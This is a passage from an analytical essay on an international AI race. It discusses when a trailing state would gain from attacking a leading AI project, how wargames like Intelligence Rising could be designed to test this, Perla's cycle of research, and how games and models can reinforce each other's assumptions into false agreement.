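Other race models still leave attacks out. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, "preemption" means deploying AI first. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, which becomes less attractive as the damage from retaliation grows, and argues that an AI race has no comparable threat of retaliation. Under MAIM, the threat would instead come before deployment, so whether deterrence can work depends largely on a rival's ability to find and damage the project in time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also has no option to attack, although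 it cites both *Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Manhattan Trap*.

None of this establishes how likely an attack is. Patell and Guest point out that estimates differ widely, and they place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. The 2025 article by Burdette and colleagues on six ways AI could cause a major war argues that AI probably won't cause one.

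### How a model can choose what a game should vary

A model can also help organisers who have enough players to test only one condition. The table starts from the example with an enmity of 0.9 and shows how far each quantity would have to change, with the others fixed, before an attack was no longer worthwhile.

| Quantity | Starting value | An attack stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner-up's enmity** | 0.9 | Below 0.67 |
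| **Chance of success** | 0.5 | Below 0.29 |
| **Cost of attacking** | 0.1 | Above 0.17 |
| **Value of stopping the leader** | 0.4 | Below 0.26 |
| **Leader's safety level** | 0.6 | Never, even at 1 |

If the runner-up's enmity is this high, the model predicts that changing the leader's safety level won't affect the decision. Organisers would probably learn more by varying the guarantee of autonomy. They could start each session when the runner-up's government learns that its rival is months from deployment, which would make sessions much shorter by skipping the earlier years of the race. They could then tell a random half of the groups that the leader has offered a guarantee. The scoring would have to reward a runner-up for staying independent, since otherwise the guarantee would have no value in the game. If the guarantee reduced attacks from 50 to 20 percent of sessions, organisers would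 need about 40 sessions with it and 40 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Players could contradict the prediction of Patell and Guest's model that a state can't reassure a rival by spending money it will lose whatever it does later. A state that planned to dominate its rival would pay the same amount to avoid being attacked first. A loss that depends on the state's later behaviour might work, if it is large enough. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. American developers could use the chips remotely in the meantime.

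Organisers could show some groups an expensive gesture and others a deposit of chips worth the same amount. If the gesture reassured players as much as the deposit did, the model would be wrong about how those players judge a rival's intentions. If neither had any effect, the deposit might have been too small. Patell and Guest worry about this, because a sum that looks enormous today could seem trivial to a country with decisive AI.

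### Perla's cycle of research

The American wargaming specialist Peter Perla called this exchange between methods the cycle of research. Perla and Granting (1986), in *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis*, had discussed the uses of wargaming for the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that advises the US Navy. Perla first proposed the cycle itself in his book *The Art of Wargaming*, according to an article in War on the Rocks. CNA's *The Cycle of Research* (2021) summarises what each method contributes:

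- **Wargames** find questions for analysts to explore and recommendations to try out in exercises.
- **Analysis** develops theories that people can test in wargames and suggests possibilities for exercises.
- **Exercises** teach analysts about the realities of warfare and show wargamers what is practical.

An exercise in this sense uses real people and equipment, unlike a tabletop exercise. Perla's *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning* (2022) also included real operations and history.

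Neither Intelligence Rising nor the algebra can supply the chance that an attack would succeed, but an exercise could help estimate it. A company could hire hackers to interfere with one of its own training runs and see how long its staff took to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert AI sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. A modeller could use the time that programme took to recover as some evidence of what a successful attack is worth.

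Games and models fit together better if organisers plan for it. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks advised designers and sponsors to work out in advance how a game will connect to other research. In an AI race game, the designer could ask the runner-up's players, just before they decide whether to attack, to estimate their chance of success and say how they would feel about a rival's safe victory. A modeller could then check whether the players who attacked were the ones who, according to the formula, stood to gain from it.

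### How methods can agree for the wrong reason

Combining methods can also create false agreement, in which two methods reach the same conclusion only because an assumption in one was taken from the other. Suppose a game designer gives losing teams no points, and they often attack. A modeller sees this and sets enmity at 0.9, which makes attacking the runner-up's best choice in the model too. A second designer then cites the model as a reason to include an attack in the next game's scenario. All three results depend on the first designer's scoring rule, even though they look like independent evidence of the danger.

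Something similar has happened on a smaller scale in the published work. Katzke and Futerman present the attacks in Intelligence Rising as evidence in addition to their theory. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain those attacks by saying that the losing state could see deployment as an existential threat, which is the premise of the theory. The game's rules also made a rival's victory final. Later works then cite *The Manhattan Trap*. They include Patell and Guest's paper and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which warns that a race could help tip a crisis over Taiwan into war. Each work may have good arguments of its own, but counting them as separate confirmations would exaggerate the evidence.

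The nuclear games between language models have a similar weakness, because some scenarios gave the models the argument that Payne counted as support for a theory of war. The games would have tested the theory better if the models had been left to infer that time was short.

A made-up example shows how much this kind of double counting can matter. Suppose a reader thinks a theory has a 25 percent chance of being right, and then sees a result three times as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. The reader's confidence should rise to 50 percent, and a second, independent result of the same strength should raise it to 75 percent. If the second result only repeats an assumption behind the first, confidence should stay at 50 percent.

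Being careful about what passes between games and models is a better precaution against false agreement than keeping them entirely separate, which would end the exchange that makes Perla's cycle useful. A modeller can borrow from Intelligence Rising the possibility that a runner-up attacks, without assuming anything about how common such attacks would be. Evidence about enmity should come from elsewhere, such as what Chinese and American officials say privately about living under a rival's AI. The game's designers could also change the scoring so that a losing team keeps something if the winner respects its autonomy. If runners-up still attacked as often, the scoring rule would be a less likely explanation for the attacks.
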